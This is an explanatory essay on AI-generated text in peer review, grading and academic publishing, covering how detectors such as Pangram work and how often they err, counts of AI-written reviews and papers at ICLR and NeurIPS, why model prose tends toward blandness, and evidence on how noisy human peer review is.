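# Whether AI-generated writing can replace human writing in peer review, grading and academic publishing

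## AI text in papers, reviews and essays, and how it is detected

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have used language models to write papers, reviewers have used them to assess papers, and students have used them to write essays. People disagree about whether such text can replace human writing. Some find it mediocre and think its only advantage is its low cost. Others would judge a text on its merits, regardless of who or what wrote it. Still others think human writing gives evidence that someone has thought about the subject or will answer for the claims, and that machine text lacks this evidence even when it is equally good.

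AI-generated text gets most or all of its wording from a language model. AI-assisted text is written by a person who uses a model to edit it or draft part of it. The boundary between the two is blurry, and this affects almost every number below.

### How a paper reaches a decision, and what a grade certifies

In peer review, independent experts assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor looks at the submission first and may reject it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor sends it to a few researchers in the field, who each write a review consisting mostly of criticisms and a recommendation. The editor then decides. At a journal, a favorable first decision is usually an invitation to revise and resubmit, and the editor accepts the paper later if the revision is satisfactory.

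Computer science does most of its reviewing through large conferences, with short reviewing windows and a single round, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. One of the main machine learning conferences is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where senior researchers called area chairs act as editors. The call for papers for ICLR 2027 set a deadline of September 25, 2026. Reviews came out in early November, authors could argue with their reviewers until November 18, and decisions were due on December 16, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026). ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews, so outsiders can study them, and much of what is known about AI text in peer review comes from this record.

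*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that reviewers are mostly graduate students, postdocs and junior professors, and that almost none of them are paid. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people to handle them. With so much unpaid work, it is understandable that reviewers are tempted to have a language model write their reviews.

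A grade certifies something about the student, unlike an acceptance, which certifies a paper. A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War wants to find out whether the student understands the material and can build an argument from it, and doesn't need the essay for its own sake. Through the grade, the teacher reports the result to people who never read the essay, such as employers and admissions officers. Acceptances also serve partly as evidence about people, since universities hire researchers on the strength of their accepted papers.

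### Quality, cost and purpose

Arguments about AI writing tend to conflate whether the AI text is as good as the human text, whether it is cheaper, and whether it serves the same purpose. For example, a model's essay might be better than the student's and cost nothing, but the teacher would learn nothing about the student from it. But an author looking for errors before submission has little reason to care whether a person or a model finds them.

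Reviews are the harder case because people disagree about what a review is for. The economist Alex Imas argues that whether to forbid fully AI-generated reviews depends on whether we want human judgment in the process at all. If models can replace that judgment, Imas argues, conferences should run the models themselves and drop the reviewers. Emi (2025) relays this argument and agrees with it in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*. Emi works for Pangram, which sells AI detection and so has an interest in people caring whether AI wrote a text.

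AI saves authors writing time, but other people may have to do part of the work instead. The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS, another big machine-learning conference, object in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* that an author who submits AI-generated text leaves reviewers with the work of verifying it.

AI text can replace human text or be used alongside it. For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, as King and Worthington (2026) note in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. The journal TMLR has begun an experiment in which every submission gets one AI review, which assesses only whether the work is sound, in addition to the usual human reviews. In both cases readers know which review is AI-written, whereas the reviews in the counts below were submitted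 under the names of human reviewers.

### How a detector produces an AI score

Most of those counts rely on a detector, usually Pangram's. Early detectors estimated how likely a language model would have been to choose each successive word in a text, and classified predictable text as machine-written. According to *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), the company's own explanation, such detectors wrongly flagged the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated because it appeared so often in models' training data that every word looked predictable.

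Pangram instead trained a classifier, a neural network that sorts texts into categories. The company takes a large set of human-written texts, has a language model write a version of each with the same length, topic and tone, and trains the network on the pairs. Because topic and length match within each pair, the network can't use them to tell the texts apart and has to learn patterns in the wording.

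Pangram scores a paper by dividing it into windows of roughly 250 to 350 words and estimating the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. According to the NeurIPS chairs, it flags any window with a probability above 0.75. The paper's AI score is the share of windows flagged, from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that every window exceeded the threshold, not necessarily that a model wrote every word. The score does not measure the paper's quality.

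The NeurIPS chairs took passages from ten papers published in 2022 and had a model edit or rewrite them to varying degrees. Pangram did not flag the proofread or lightly copyedited versions, but it flagged passages the model had written from a one-sentence plan. The sample was small, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for 306 academic texts from 2013 to 2015, which are too old to have been written with a language model. Pangram flagged none of the originals. After a model was asked to refine the writing, Pangram flagged 64.4% of the texts and the rival detector GPTZero flagged 37.6%. The ideas were still the human authors', but a detector cannot tell who came up with them. The two results probably differ because a model rewords far more when asked to "refine" than when asked to "proofread", and detectors respond to the amount of rewording.

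### How common AI text is

In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that some reviews of his ICLR 2026 submission were AI-generated and offered a bounty for an analysis. Pangram responded by scanning all the conference's papers and reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), citing reporting in *Nature*, puts the totals at 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. For the reviews, Pangram used a newer model that sorts text into five levels: fully human, light, medium or heavy AI editing, and fully AI-generated. The model classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

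Pangram classed 61% of the ICLR papers as mostly human-written, and 9% had AI text in more than half their length. It classed 199, about 1%, as fully AI-generated, according to TechStory. That last figure is probably a little low because ICLR had already desk-rejected and removed some fully AI-generated papers before the scan.

Other detection methods give roughly similar figures for peer reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists an earlier study that used a different detector and found almost no AI-generated reviews before 2022, but about 20% at ICLR and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which also examined that journal, warns that such counts capture reviews with minimal human editing and probably miss many in which a person judged the paper and a model polished the prose.

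Surveys can measure AI use without detectors. ICML, one of the three big machine-learning conferences, assigned its 2026 reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that, in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers responded, and those who broke the ban may have been less willing to, so the true share could well be higher.

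ICLR's 1% figure for papers looks outdated beside the 2026 figures. The chairs of the NeurIPS track that publishes arguments rather than experiments ran Pangram on its submissions and on samples from the conference's datasets track. For comparison, they also ran it on accepted papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

| Papers | AI score 0.5 or more | AI score 0.9 or more | AI score 1 |
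|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The rise within a single year is hard to dismiss, because the same detector scored both years. The levels are less certain. When the chairs cut the 2026 position papers into windows of about 100 words, the share scoring 0.9 or more dropped from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of that drop occurred because the larger windows had counted human passages as AI text, and some because the detector misses more AI text in shorter windows. The share scoring 0.5 or more fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%. Most of these papers contain a lot of AI text at either window size, but it is much less clear how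 many are AI text from end to end.

No comparable count exists yet for the ICLR 2027 reviews, and 机器之心's report on them contains only anecdotes. One author posted a review that began with a chatbot's offer of "a review of the paper".

Schools don't publish students' essays, so nobody can run an open scan of them. The nearest evidence is a paper on university applications, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), whose title states its main finding.

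### How often detectors are wrong

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a human text as AI, and a false negative when it misses an AI text. If *s* is the score a text receives and *τ* is the threshold for flagging, the false positive rate is the probability that *s* ≥ *τ* for a human text, and the false negative rate is the probability that *s* < *τ* for an AI text. Raising *τ* reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the threshold used.

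Emi reports Pangram's own figures for its false positive rate, which are 1 in 10,000 across the company's test documents and 1 in 100,000 on scientific papers. On ICLR reviews from 2022, Pangram's five-level model marked no human review as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the main independent test of AI detectors. Both researchers declare no financial interest; Imas also made the argument about human judgment discussed above. They ran the detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and matching versions written by four language models, using thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy varied widely between detectors. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of human passages at the loosest threshold and none at 0.5 or above. It missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI passages, depending on the threshold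 and the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged roughly nine in ten or more at every threshold.

Their corpus consists of news, blogs, novels, résumés and consumer reviews, with no papers, peer reviews or student essays. Epoch AI, a research organisation, partly filled that gap in June 2026 by testing detectors on 495 human passages, a third of them scientific, and on text from newer language models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Of 297 AI passages written from a plain prompt, Pangram missed none and GPTZero missed two. Miss rates can be higher in other conditions. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives from either detector on 200 human texts.

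A detector with an actual false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 495 independent human texts. Zero errors in these tests can therefore show that the rate is small, but can't confirm the figure of 1 in 10,000, which only the vendor has reported.

Detection results are also less clear for text in circulation than for a test set. In a balanced sample of 1,000 news articles, Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Pangram labeled 108 of those as AI-written, while GPTZero labeled them as human-written. At least one detector was wrong in each disagreement, but it is not known which.

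### What a single flag is worth

Even a known error rate doesn't settle how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how common AI text is in the pile. Let *p* be the share of texts that are AI-generated, *m* the share of those that the detector misses, and *f* the share of human texts it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged text really is AI-generated is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

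Pangram's worst results at any threshold in Jabarian and Imas's test were roughly *m* = 4% of AI texts missed and *f* = 0.1% of human texts wrongly flagged. At those rates, if 20% of 10,000 texts are AI-generated, the detector catches 1,920 of the 2,000 AI texts and wrongly flags 8 of the 8,000 human ones, so about 99.6% of its flags are correct. If only 1% are AI-generated, it catches 96 and wrongly flags about 10, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts instead, with AI text still at 1%, it would catch the same 96 but wrongly flag 99 human texts, and about half of its flags would be correct.

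At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 60 of the 15,899 ICLR 2026 reviews classed as fully AI-generated would be mistakes, which would barely change the 21% figure. The same rate would produce about 19 mistakes among the 199 flagged papers, while the vendor's rate for scientific papers would probably produce none. The true number is probably closer to none, because the detector would have to misclassify window after window of a human-written paper to class it as fully AI-generated.

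A detector's average accuracy is little comfort to someone accused of using AI. After a critic accused a prize-winning short story of being AI-generated, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) discussed what a claim of accuracy means for one particular text in *Pangram is not an oracle*. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram judged a 300-word passage of his to be entirely AI-written, then judged the 5,000-word essay containing it to be entirely human, both with high confidence. He says he used no AI. Outsiders can't check that, but the two verdicts can't both be right. ICLR uses detectors only to sort cases for an area chair, who must find concrete evidence, such as invented references, before the conference acts.

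Students also face a cumulative risk of false accusation because they hand in many essays. The admissions study found very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but the rates were higher per applicant, since each had submitted several essays, and higher still when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human essays and its errors are independent, a student who writes fifty honest essays over a degree has about a 5% chance of at least one false accusation. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose natural style resembles a model's will write that way in every essay. Such a student's risk would be higher than 5%, and most other students' would be lower.

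## The case that AI writing is mediocre and only cheap

An editor can reject a paper for bad prose without accusing anyone of using AI. Kevin Munger (2026), a social scientist and journal editor, bases his argument in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad* on this point. Over two months, three reputable journals asked him to review papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. He complained to the editors, who said they would do nothing. Some said they couldn't, because their publisher had ruled out enforcing the policy.

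Munger thinks it plausible that journals should run every article through the AI detector Pangram. A colleague worries that once a detector is part of the bureaucracy, it will stay there long after it stops being useful. They agree that editors can already desk-reject papers for poor prose without raising the question of AI use. Munger guesses that finding reviewers, collecting their reviews and reaching a first decision takes an editor about 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' own time.

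He does not object to AI as such. He edits the journal that Munger, Guess and Hargittai introduced in *Quantitative Description of Digital Media*, and its editors assume that contributors to a coming special issue will use AI at every stage. Contributors must verify the output, and it must be good. The editors find that manuscripts written from a single prompt often do not meet that second requirement.

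John Warner, who taught writing for many years, goes much further in Biblioracle's *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*. He holds that writing is communication from one particular mind to another, so he doesn't count a model's output as writing, however fluent it is. It reminds him of essays he received long before ChatGPT from students drilled in the five-paragraph essay. He called these "writing-related simulations", full of thesaurus words the students only half understood but used because they sounded smart. Warner also quotes Ethan Mollick, a prominent writer on working with AI, who calls careless AI posts "meaning-shaped attention vampires". Readers take polished sentences as a sign of effort, work to decode them, and get little from them. Mollick still recommends AI for checking drafts and for people who struggle to write, whereas Warner thinks it has almost nothing to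 offer writers.

*Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (benedante, 2025) excerpts a *New York Times Magazine* essay in which Kriss describes asking an early ChatGPT for an extremely funny episode of *The Simpsons*. It wrote a script in which the Simpsons tickle each other and laugh. Later models don't do this, but Kriss thinks they still work by the same loose association. When he asked one for a moving essay about pebbles, it used the word "quiet" ten times in 759 words.

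### Four claims in one

The complaint that AI writing is mediocre and only cheap combines four claims: that typical AI text is middling, that even the best of it falls short of excellent, that authors who use it can't tell, and that its low cost brings in work nobody would otherwise have written. Some of these could be true even if others are false.

Many people who don't object to AI agree that its typical output is mediocre. Mike the Mad Biologist, in *'AI' Is Very Good at Mediocrity*, points out that much office writing only has to be intelligible, and that a reliably mediocre tool would be very helpful to colleagues who write badly. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026), in *The unwritten and the unread*, read 60 to 80 papers for two academic roundtables in a year. Only one struck him as pure AI slop, meaning text produced with little effort or thought, but he suspected that a model had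 helped draft many of the others, and he meant this as a criticism.

Kriss's word counts are weaker evidence of mediocrity than they look. He reports that "delve" appeared in about one in 10,000 biomedical abstracts in 2022 and that its use had risen by 2,700% by 2024, which is still only about one abstract in 360. A favorite word shows where a text came from, but it is a flaw only when it is repeated. As the journalist Max Read writes in *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, a single AI answer looks perfectly smooth, and the strangeness shows when you read a lot of them.

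Munger says "I can tell" to explain how he recognized the three papers. But people remember the bad AI prose they spot and mistake AI prose that is good enough to pass for human writing, so their misses never count against their belief that they can tell. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) doubts that any human editor can keep telling AI writing from human writing. If that is right, critics are judging AI writing by its worst examples. Experiments that hide the source from readers avoid this problem, and a later section covers them.

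There is little evidence about how good the best AI writing is. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, wrote in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* (late 2025) that models produce a great sentence now and then but never many in a row. A Techdirt writer (2026) had a model draft a post on a court case the writer had already covered, and found the draft "not bad" but worse than the original, while admitting to being extremely biased. Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* that he hates AI imitations of his style because they capture all the quirks he likes least. Two of the three were comparing a model's writing with their own, and newer models have come out since all three wrote.

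Authors may not notice that AI writing is mediocre, because an author sees one paper and an editor sees hundreds. A phrase that seems fresh to the author may be the fiftieth of its kind the editor has read that month, so even an author with good taste could miss the problem. Warner's example of an author who can't tell is Steven Rosenbaum, whose book about AI and truth turned out to contain quotations that AI had made up. Rosenbaum told *Wired* he would sooner give up writing than give up using AI to write. But the false quotations were a failure to check facts, which is weak evidence about his ear for prose.

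Some authors can clearly tell good AI writing from bad. In Professor Synapse's *by AI*, the writer drafts nearly everything with a model and considers one of the resulting books their best work, but then regenerated a short story five or more times and was still dissatisfied with it.

Alexander Kustov (2026), in *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI*, estimates that producing a manuscript takes around $100 and a few hours. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, reports that the editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* expect more than 2,000 submissions this year, a large increase. This fits the claim that cheap text brings in extra papers, but a count of submissions can't show that the extra papers are worse. Belshaw mostly blames the pressure on academics to publish, which existed before ChatGPT.

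Extra mediocre work needn't do much harm if people can ignore it. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) makes this point about fiction, where readers can skip the bad books and may enjoy some of the middling ones. But someone at a journal has to open every submission and decide on it. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, disputes even the claim that AI writing is cheap. His July 2026 editorial says AI has made scientific publishing slower, worse and more expensive. Zhao Bin of Fudan University replies in 虎嗅网's *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026) that Thorp counts the added work of checking but leaves out the labor AI saves elsewhere in science. Both can be right, because the savings don't go to the journals.

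### Why models write like this

Language models are first trained to predict the next word. This training minimizes the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared the result to a compressed photograph. On this view, AI prose is bland because the model keeps the gist of the web and fills the gaps by interpolation, much as an image program estimates a missing pixel by averaging its neighbors.

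I doubt prediction can be the whole story.

Training rewards a model for matching how often each word occurs, including rare ones, so a perfect predictor would write "delve" about as often as its sources did. Chatbots can also pick words other than the likeliest one. A setting called temperature, *T*, raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. At *T* = 1, the probabilities don't change. At *T* = 0.5, a choice between two words at 80% and 20% becomes roughly 94% and 6%, which makes the text more predictable, but anyone running the model can change the setting.

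The early models are better evidence. They also learned by predicting the next word, and Kriss found them strange and funny. In a passage that Longreads reprints, he recalls a headline reading "Spiders Are Getting Smarter, and So, So Loud" and a novel with a chapter called "The Wetness of the Potatoes". Lambert also thinks base models, which have been trained only to predict the next word, can write very well, though unreliably. If prediction caused the blandness, these models should be the blandest.

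Lambert mostly blames the next stage, in which companies tune a model towards answers that people rate highly. Readers disagree about style, and averaging their ratings favors styles that nobody dislikes. Suppose three equal groups of readers each rate their own favorite style 10 and the other groups' favorites 3. Each of these styles averages 5.3, so a bland style that everyone rates 6 beats them all, although it is nobody's favorite.

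The way companies collect ratings probably makes this worse. They often pay raters per item, so a rater who spends longer on a rich or difficult answer earns less. Raters also tend to favor length and flattery. Companies train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, but Lambert thinks the best writing takes a clear position. Professor Synapse adds that raters did like the patterns that now annoy readers. Training then made models repeat them until people grew tired of them.

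Kriss instead blames the bad metaphors on models' lack of physical experience. Virginia Woolf could call the sea a "great plateful of blue water" because she had seen the sea and sat down hungry to a meal. A model has done neither, so it attaches tastes and colors to abstractions like grief. Read suspects that tuning is to blame here too, since a line about the taste of sorrow impresses people who are skimming. Different raters might fix the problem if Read is right, but no amount of tuning on text would fix it if Kriss is.

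The training that has made models so good at code and mathematics relies on software that can test a program or check a formal proof. A model can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Nobody has a comparable test for a good paragraph. Lambert says in Interconnects' *How I Write* that this kind of training pushes models "into doing rather than writing".

OpenAI has more or less confirmed the trade-off. In January 2026, users complained that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and harder to read than the older GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I think we just screwed that up", and explained that the company had put coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Lambert says OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 almost immediately because it was slow and uneconomic, and he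 sees little money in better prose.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, and Altman promised that its successors would write better. Lambert sees no fundamental barrier to a model that writes well, but he thinks someone would have to rebuild the later stages of training to produce one. Even then, he didn't expect models to come close to the best human writers within a few years. Zhao accuses Thorp of treating early faults as permanent. The same criticism would apply to anyone who says models can never write well, but not to Munger, who is talking about the papers he gets now.

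### Most human writing is mediocre too

The main objection is that critics compare AI with writers like Woolf, when few academics write that well. Kustov argues that AI already does most social science research tasks better than the average professor worldwide, and that academics hold it to a standard they have never applied to themselves. In *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI, Part III*, he says that scholars were producing slop at scale for decades before ChatGPT, and points to findings that failed to replicate and citations of papers nobody had read. In a passage that Miller (2026) quotes in *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI*, Kustov adds that people at least track how often models make things up.

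Read makes a similar point about magazines, comparing chatbot prose to the short, knowing blurbs that overworked editors used to write for the front pages. Those blurbs were glib for much the same reason, since a distinctive voice costs money and few readers will pay for one. Warner's example of human students using a thesaurus also supports the objection, because it shows that people write this way too.

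If a model's text replaces a paper that someone would have written anyway, the fair comparison is with the median author's work, and the model's text may well be better. But if no one would have written the paper otherwise, it also has to be worth the time of the people who must read it. So Kustov's argument is strong against the claim that AI text is worse than what it replaces, but much weaker against Munger's complaint about volume.

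Defenders of human writing also reply that a person's mediocre draft may contain a thought worth finding. Chiang says a writer's first draft is "an original idea expressed poorly", whereas a model offers an unoriginal idea expressed clearly. The writer can tell how the draft differs from what they meant, and that guides the rewriting. Overland's *With respect to the poor essay* values the essay for showing a reader how someone else thinks, even when the reader rejects the conclusion. In Tech & Learning's *Has AI As A Writing Partner Been Oversold?*, a teacher reports that students' grammar has improved a lot in recent years while the content of their writing has got worse.

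No one knows how often a clumsy draft hides a good idea. A researcher with a good idea can also have a model write it up, and the polished version will contain the idea too.

The reply also raises a problem for Munger. An editor who desk-rejects papers for bad prose will reject some of the poorly expressed original ideas that Chiang wants to protect. That risk used to be tolerable because poor writing in human-written papers tends to go with poorer research, according to Mathijs De Vaan of Berkeley in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026). De Vaan finds that the relationship reverses when models do the writing, and polished, complex prose often accompanies papers that don't get accepted. An editor who follows Munger's advice therefore can't rely on polish and has to read closely enough to tell a paper that lacks ideas from one that is only badly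 written, which will take longer than the quick desk rejection Munger has in mind.

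## The case for judging a text without asking who wrote it

Munger would reject a bad paper whether or not a model wrote it. Defenders of AI writing want editors to judge good papers the same way, by whether the argument holds and the results are right rather than by who or what chose the words. Kustov objects to what he calls a "one-drop rule", under which any trace of AI taints the whole work.

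His own essay is a test case. It went viral among academics in March 2026 and attributed most faculty opposition to AI to "status protection dressed up as principle". A postscript disclosed that an AI agent had written it from Kustov's social media posts and notes. In the Times Higher Education reply *Faculty are right that AI output is mediocre. They’re wrong about why*, the business law professor Creel (2026) calls the essay sharp and persuasive, and credits Kustov because the ideas and judgments were his. Dave Karpf, who had mocked the essay on social media, concedes in *can ai replace social science researchers* that the journal article is probably dead as academia's main unit of output. Both argued with the essay's claims, as defenders of AI writing want readers to do.

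### The precedent of blind review

Many journals and conferences already hide authors' names from reviewers, because names sway them. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) cites a controlled experiment at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference. Compared with reviewers who could not see who had written the papers, those who could were significantly more likely to ask for papers by famous authors and from prestigious institutions, and to favor them. Knowing that AI wrote a paper could likewise bias reviewers against it for reasons unrelated to its content.

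Reviewers are also unreliable when the paper hasn't changed. *Publishing Without Journals* describes an experiment in which researchers resubmitted published papers to the journals that had printed them. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. The journals reviewed nine of the papers again and rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Nine papers is a tiny sample, but NeurIPS has since run much larger tests.

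### How often two committees agree

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each paper to two committees. They had split the reviewers between the committees at random, and each committee decided independently (Cortes and Lawrence 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

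The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. This time the committees didn't know that a second copy of each paper existed, though the authors did and had to answer both sets of reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
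| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| One committee's rejected papers that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23% disagreement rate understates how much the 2021 committees differed over which papers to accept, because most of their agreement was about papers that both rejected. Each committee rejected half of the papers the other accepted. That is clearly better than chance. If each had accepted a share *p* of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them. At the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%, that gives 35.1% disagreement, and each committee would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the other accepted.

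Cortes and Lawrence traced this to the scores. They modeled reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ,

where *f* is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is how generous the reviewer generally is, and *ε* is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once the chairs had corrected for generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share.

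Some of this disagreement is legitimate difference of opinion. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs about papers on which the committees had split, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. In other cases one committee had found a wrong proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. Some authors also put more effort into defending the copy with the higher scores, which may have added to the disagreement.

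The committees did worst at picking out the best work. At NeurIPS 2021, one committee marked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other marked 25, with three in common. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations seven years after review. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, lower scores went with fewer citations. Reviewers were better at recognizing poor papers than good ones, which suits the role Munger wants them to have.

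Newer estimates suggest that ICLR's decisions haven't become more consistent. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to simulate two committees for each year from 2017 to 2025, and put their disagreement at 20 to 25%, with no robust trend. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, looked at first-round ratings, before authors reply and reviewers confer. In their model, fresh reviewers would again accept 56% of the papers accepted for 2023 but only 47% of those accepted for 2027, against 32% for random choice. The two analyses don't conflict, because Huang used final scores, where Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend.

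### What a noisy judge should want to know

Defenders of AI text take these results to mean that human approval was never a demanding standard. Anyone who calls a model's work unreliable has to compare it with the work of human committees, which reject half of each other's choices. *APRES* (2026) reports that panels of language models agree with each other more than human committees do. But agreement is a poor measure of judgment. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting the references would be consistent with each other but still wrong.

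But the noise also gives an editor a reason to ask who wrote the paper. Suppose any two reviewers' judgments of a paper have correlation *r*, and *k* reviewers score it. Under standard statistical assumptions, the best estimate of the paper's quality gives the average review a weight of

*w* = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

and gives the remaining 1 − *w* to the average quality of papers of that kind. With Cortes and Lawrence's figure of *r* = 0.5 and three reviewers, the reviews get 75% of the weight. With the 0.19 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate for first-round reviews at ICLR 2027, they get only 41%. If AI-written papers are worse on average, an editor who wants the most accurate guess should hold that against each of them, and should do so more heavily as reviews get noisier.

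The argument that a text's source is evidence of its quality applies equally to the author's university. An editor who followed it would mark down papers from obscure institutions. Journals adopted blind review to prevent this, even though hiding the author's name discards information. Judging a text without asking who wrote it is therefore better defended as a rule of fairness than as the most accurate method. It is debatable whether AI users deserve the same protection, because using a model is usually a choice, unlike lacking an established reputation.

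Inconsistent reviewing also rewards people who submit many papers. In 2021 a paper that one committee rejected still had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. At Kustov's figure of $100 per paper, someone could produce ten papers of that standard for $1,000 and expect one or two acceptances. Judging each paper purely on its merits doesn't prevent this, because the author is exploiting reviewers' mistakes in judging merit.

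### The cost of writing in English

Choosing not to use a language model is harder for someone who writes English as a second language. Suppose two researchers, one in Chicago and one in São Paulo, have the same idea and equally good data. The one in São Paulo may need extra weeks to write the paper, or money for a language editor. Hiding the names doesn't remove the disadvantage, because reviewers still see the prose. They may mistake awkward English for careless thinking, or guess from it where the author works. A language model offers the same help as a paid editor for almost nothing.

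An editor who desk-rejects papers for bad prose, as Munger recommends, would reject these authors first. A ban on AI text enforced with a detector could also penalize them for getting help. Pangram often flags human-written papers once a model has refined the writing, so the ban could easily catch an author who did all the research and asked a model only to fix the English.

I find this the most persuasive part of the case, but it only supports AI-assisted text. A researcher who needs help with English doesn't necessarily need a model to supply the argument, and a rule could allow the first kind of help without the second if anyone could tell them apart. A later section covers the evidence on whether non-native authors do better with editors in practice.

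### Mediocre prose and first-rate content

*The Economist* has joined those who point out that most humans write badly too, according to *The Economist's Blunt Take*, a summary of its article. The same point appears in *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship* (Earp, 2026), a post that the Claude model mostly wrote and the philosopher Brian Earp edited.

Knowing who wrote a text does little to settle whether its content is good, and the best evidence for this comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the maximum is *n* to the power 1 plus an excess that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved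 this by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which the excess stays above a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that this number can be 0.014. Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers. The model replaced them with number systems that have richer symmetries and so produce more unit distances.

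Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". According to *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026), a summary of the announcement, he also set aside who wrote the paper, as in blind review, and considered it as if a human had written it and submitted it to the *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal.

In October another OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, which also settles the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures, as 张 (2026) reports in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. The conjecture dates from 1991 and holds that the most extreme focusing of waves must be brief, so a wave is far less concentrated at a typical moment than in the worst case. The proof appeared on the 18th, and a version that the proof checker Lean could verify followed the next day.

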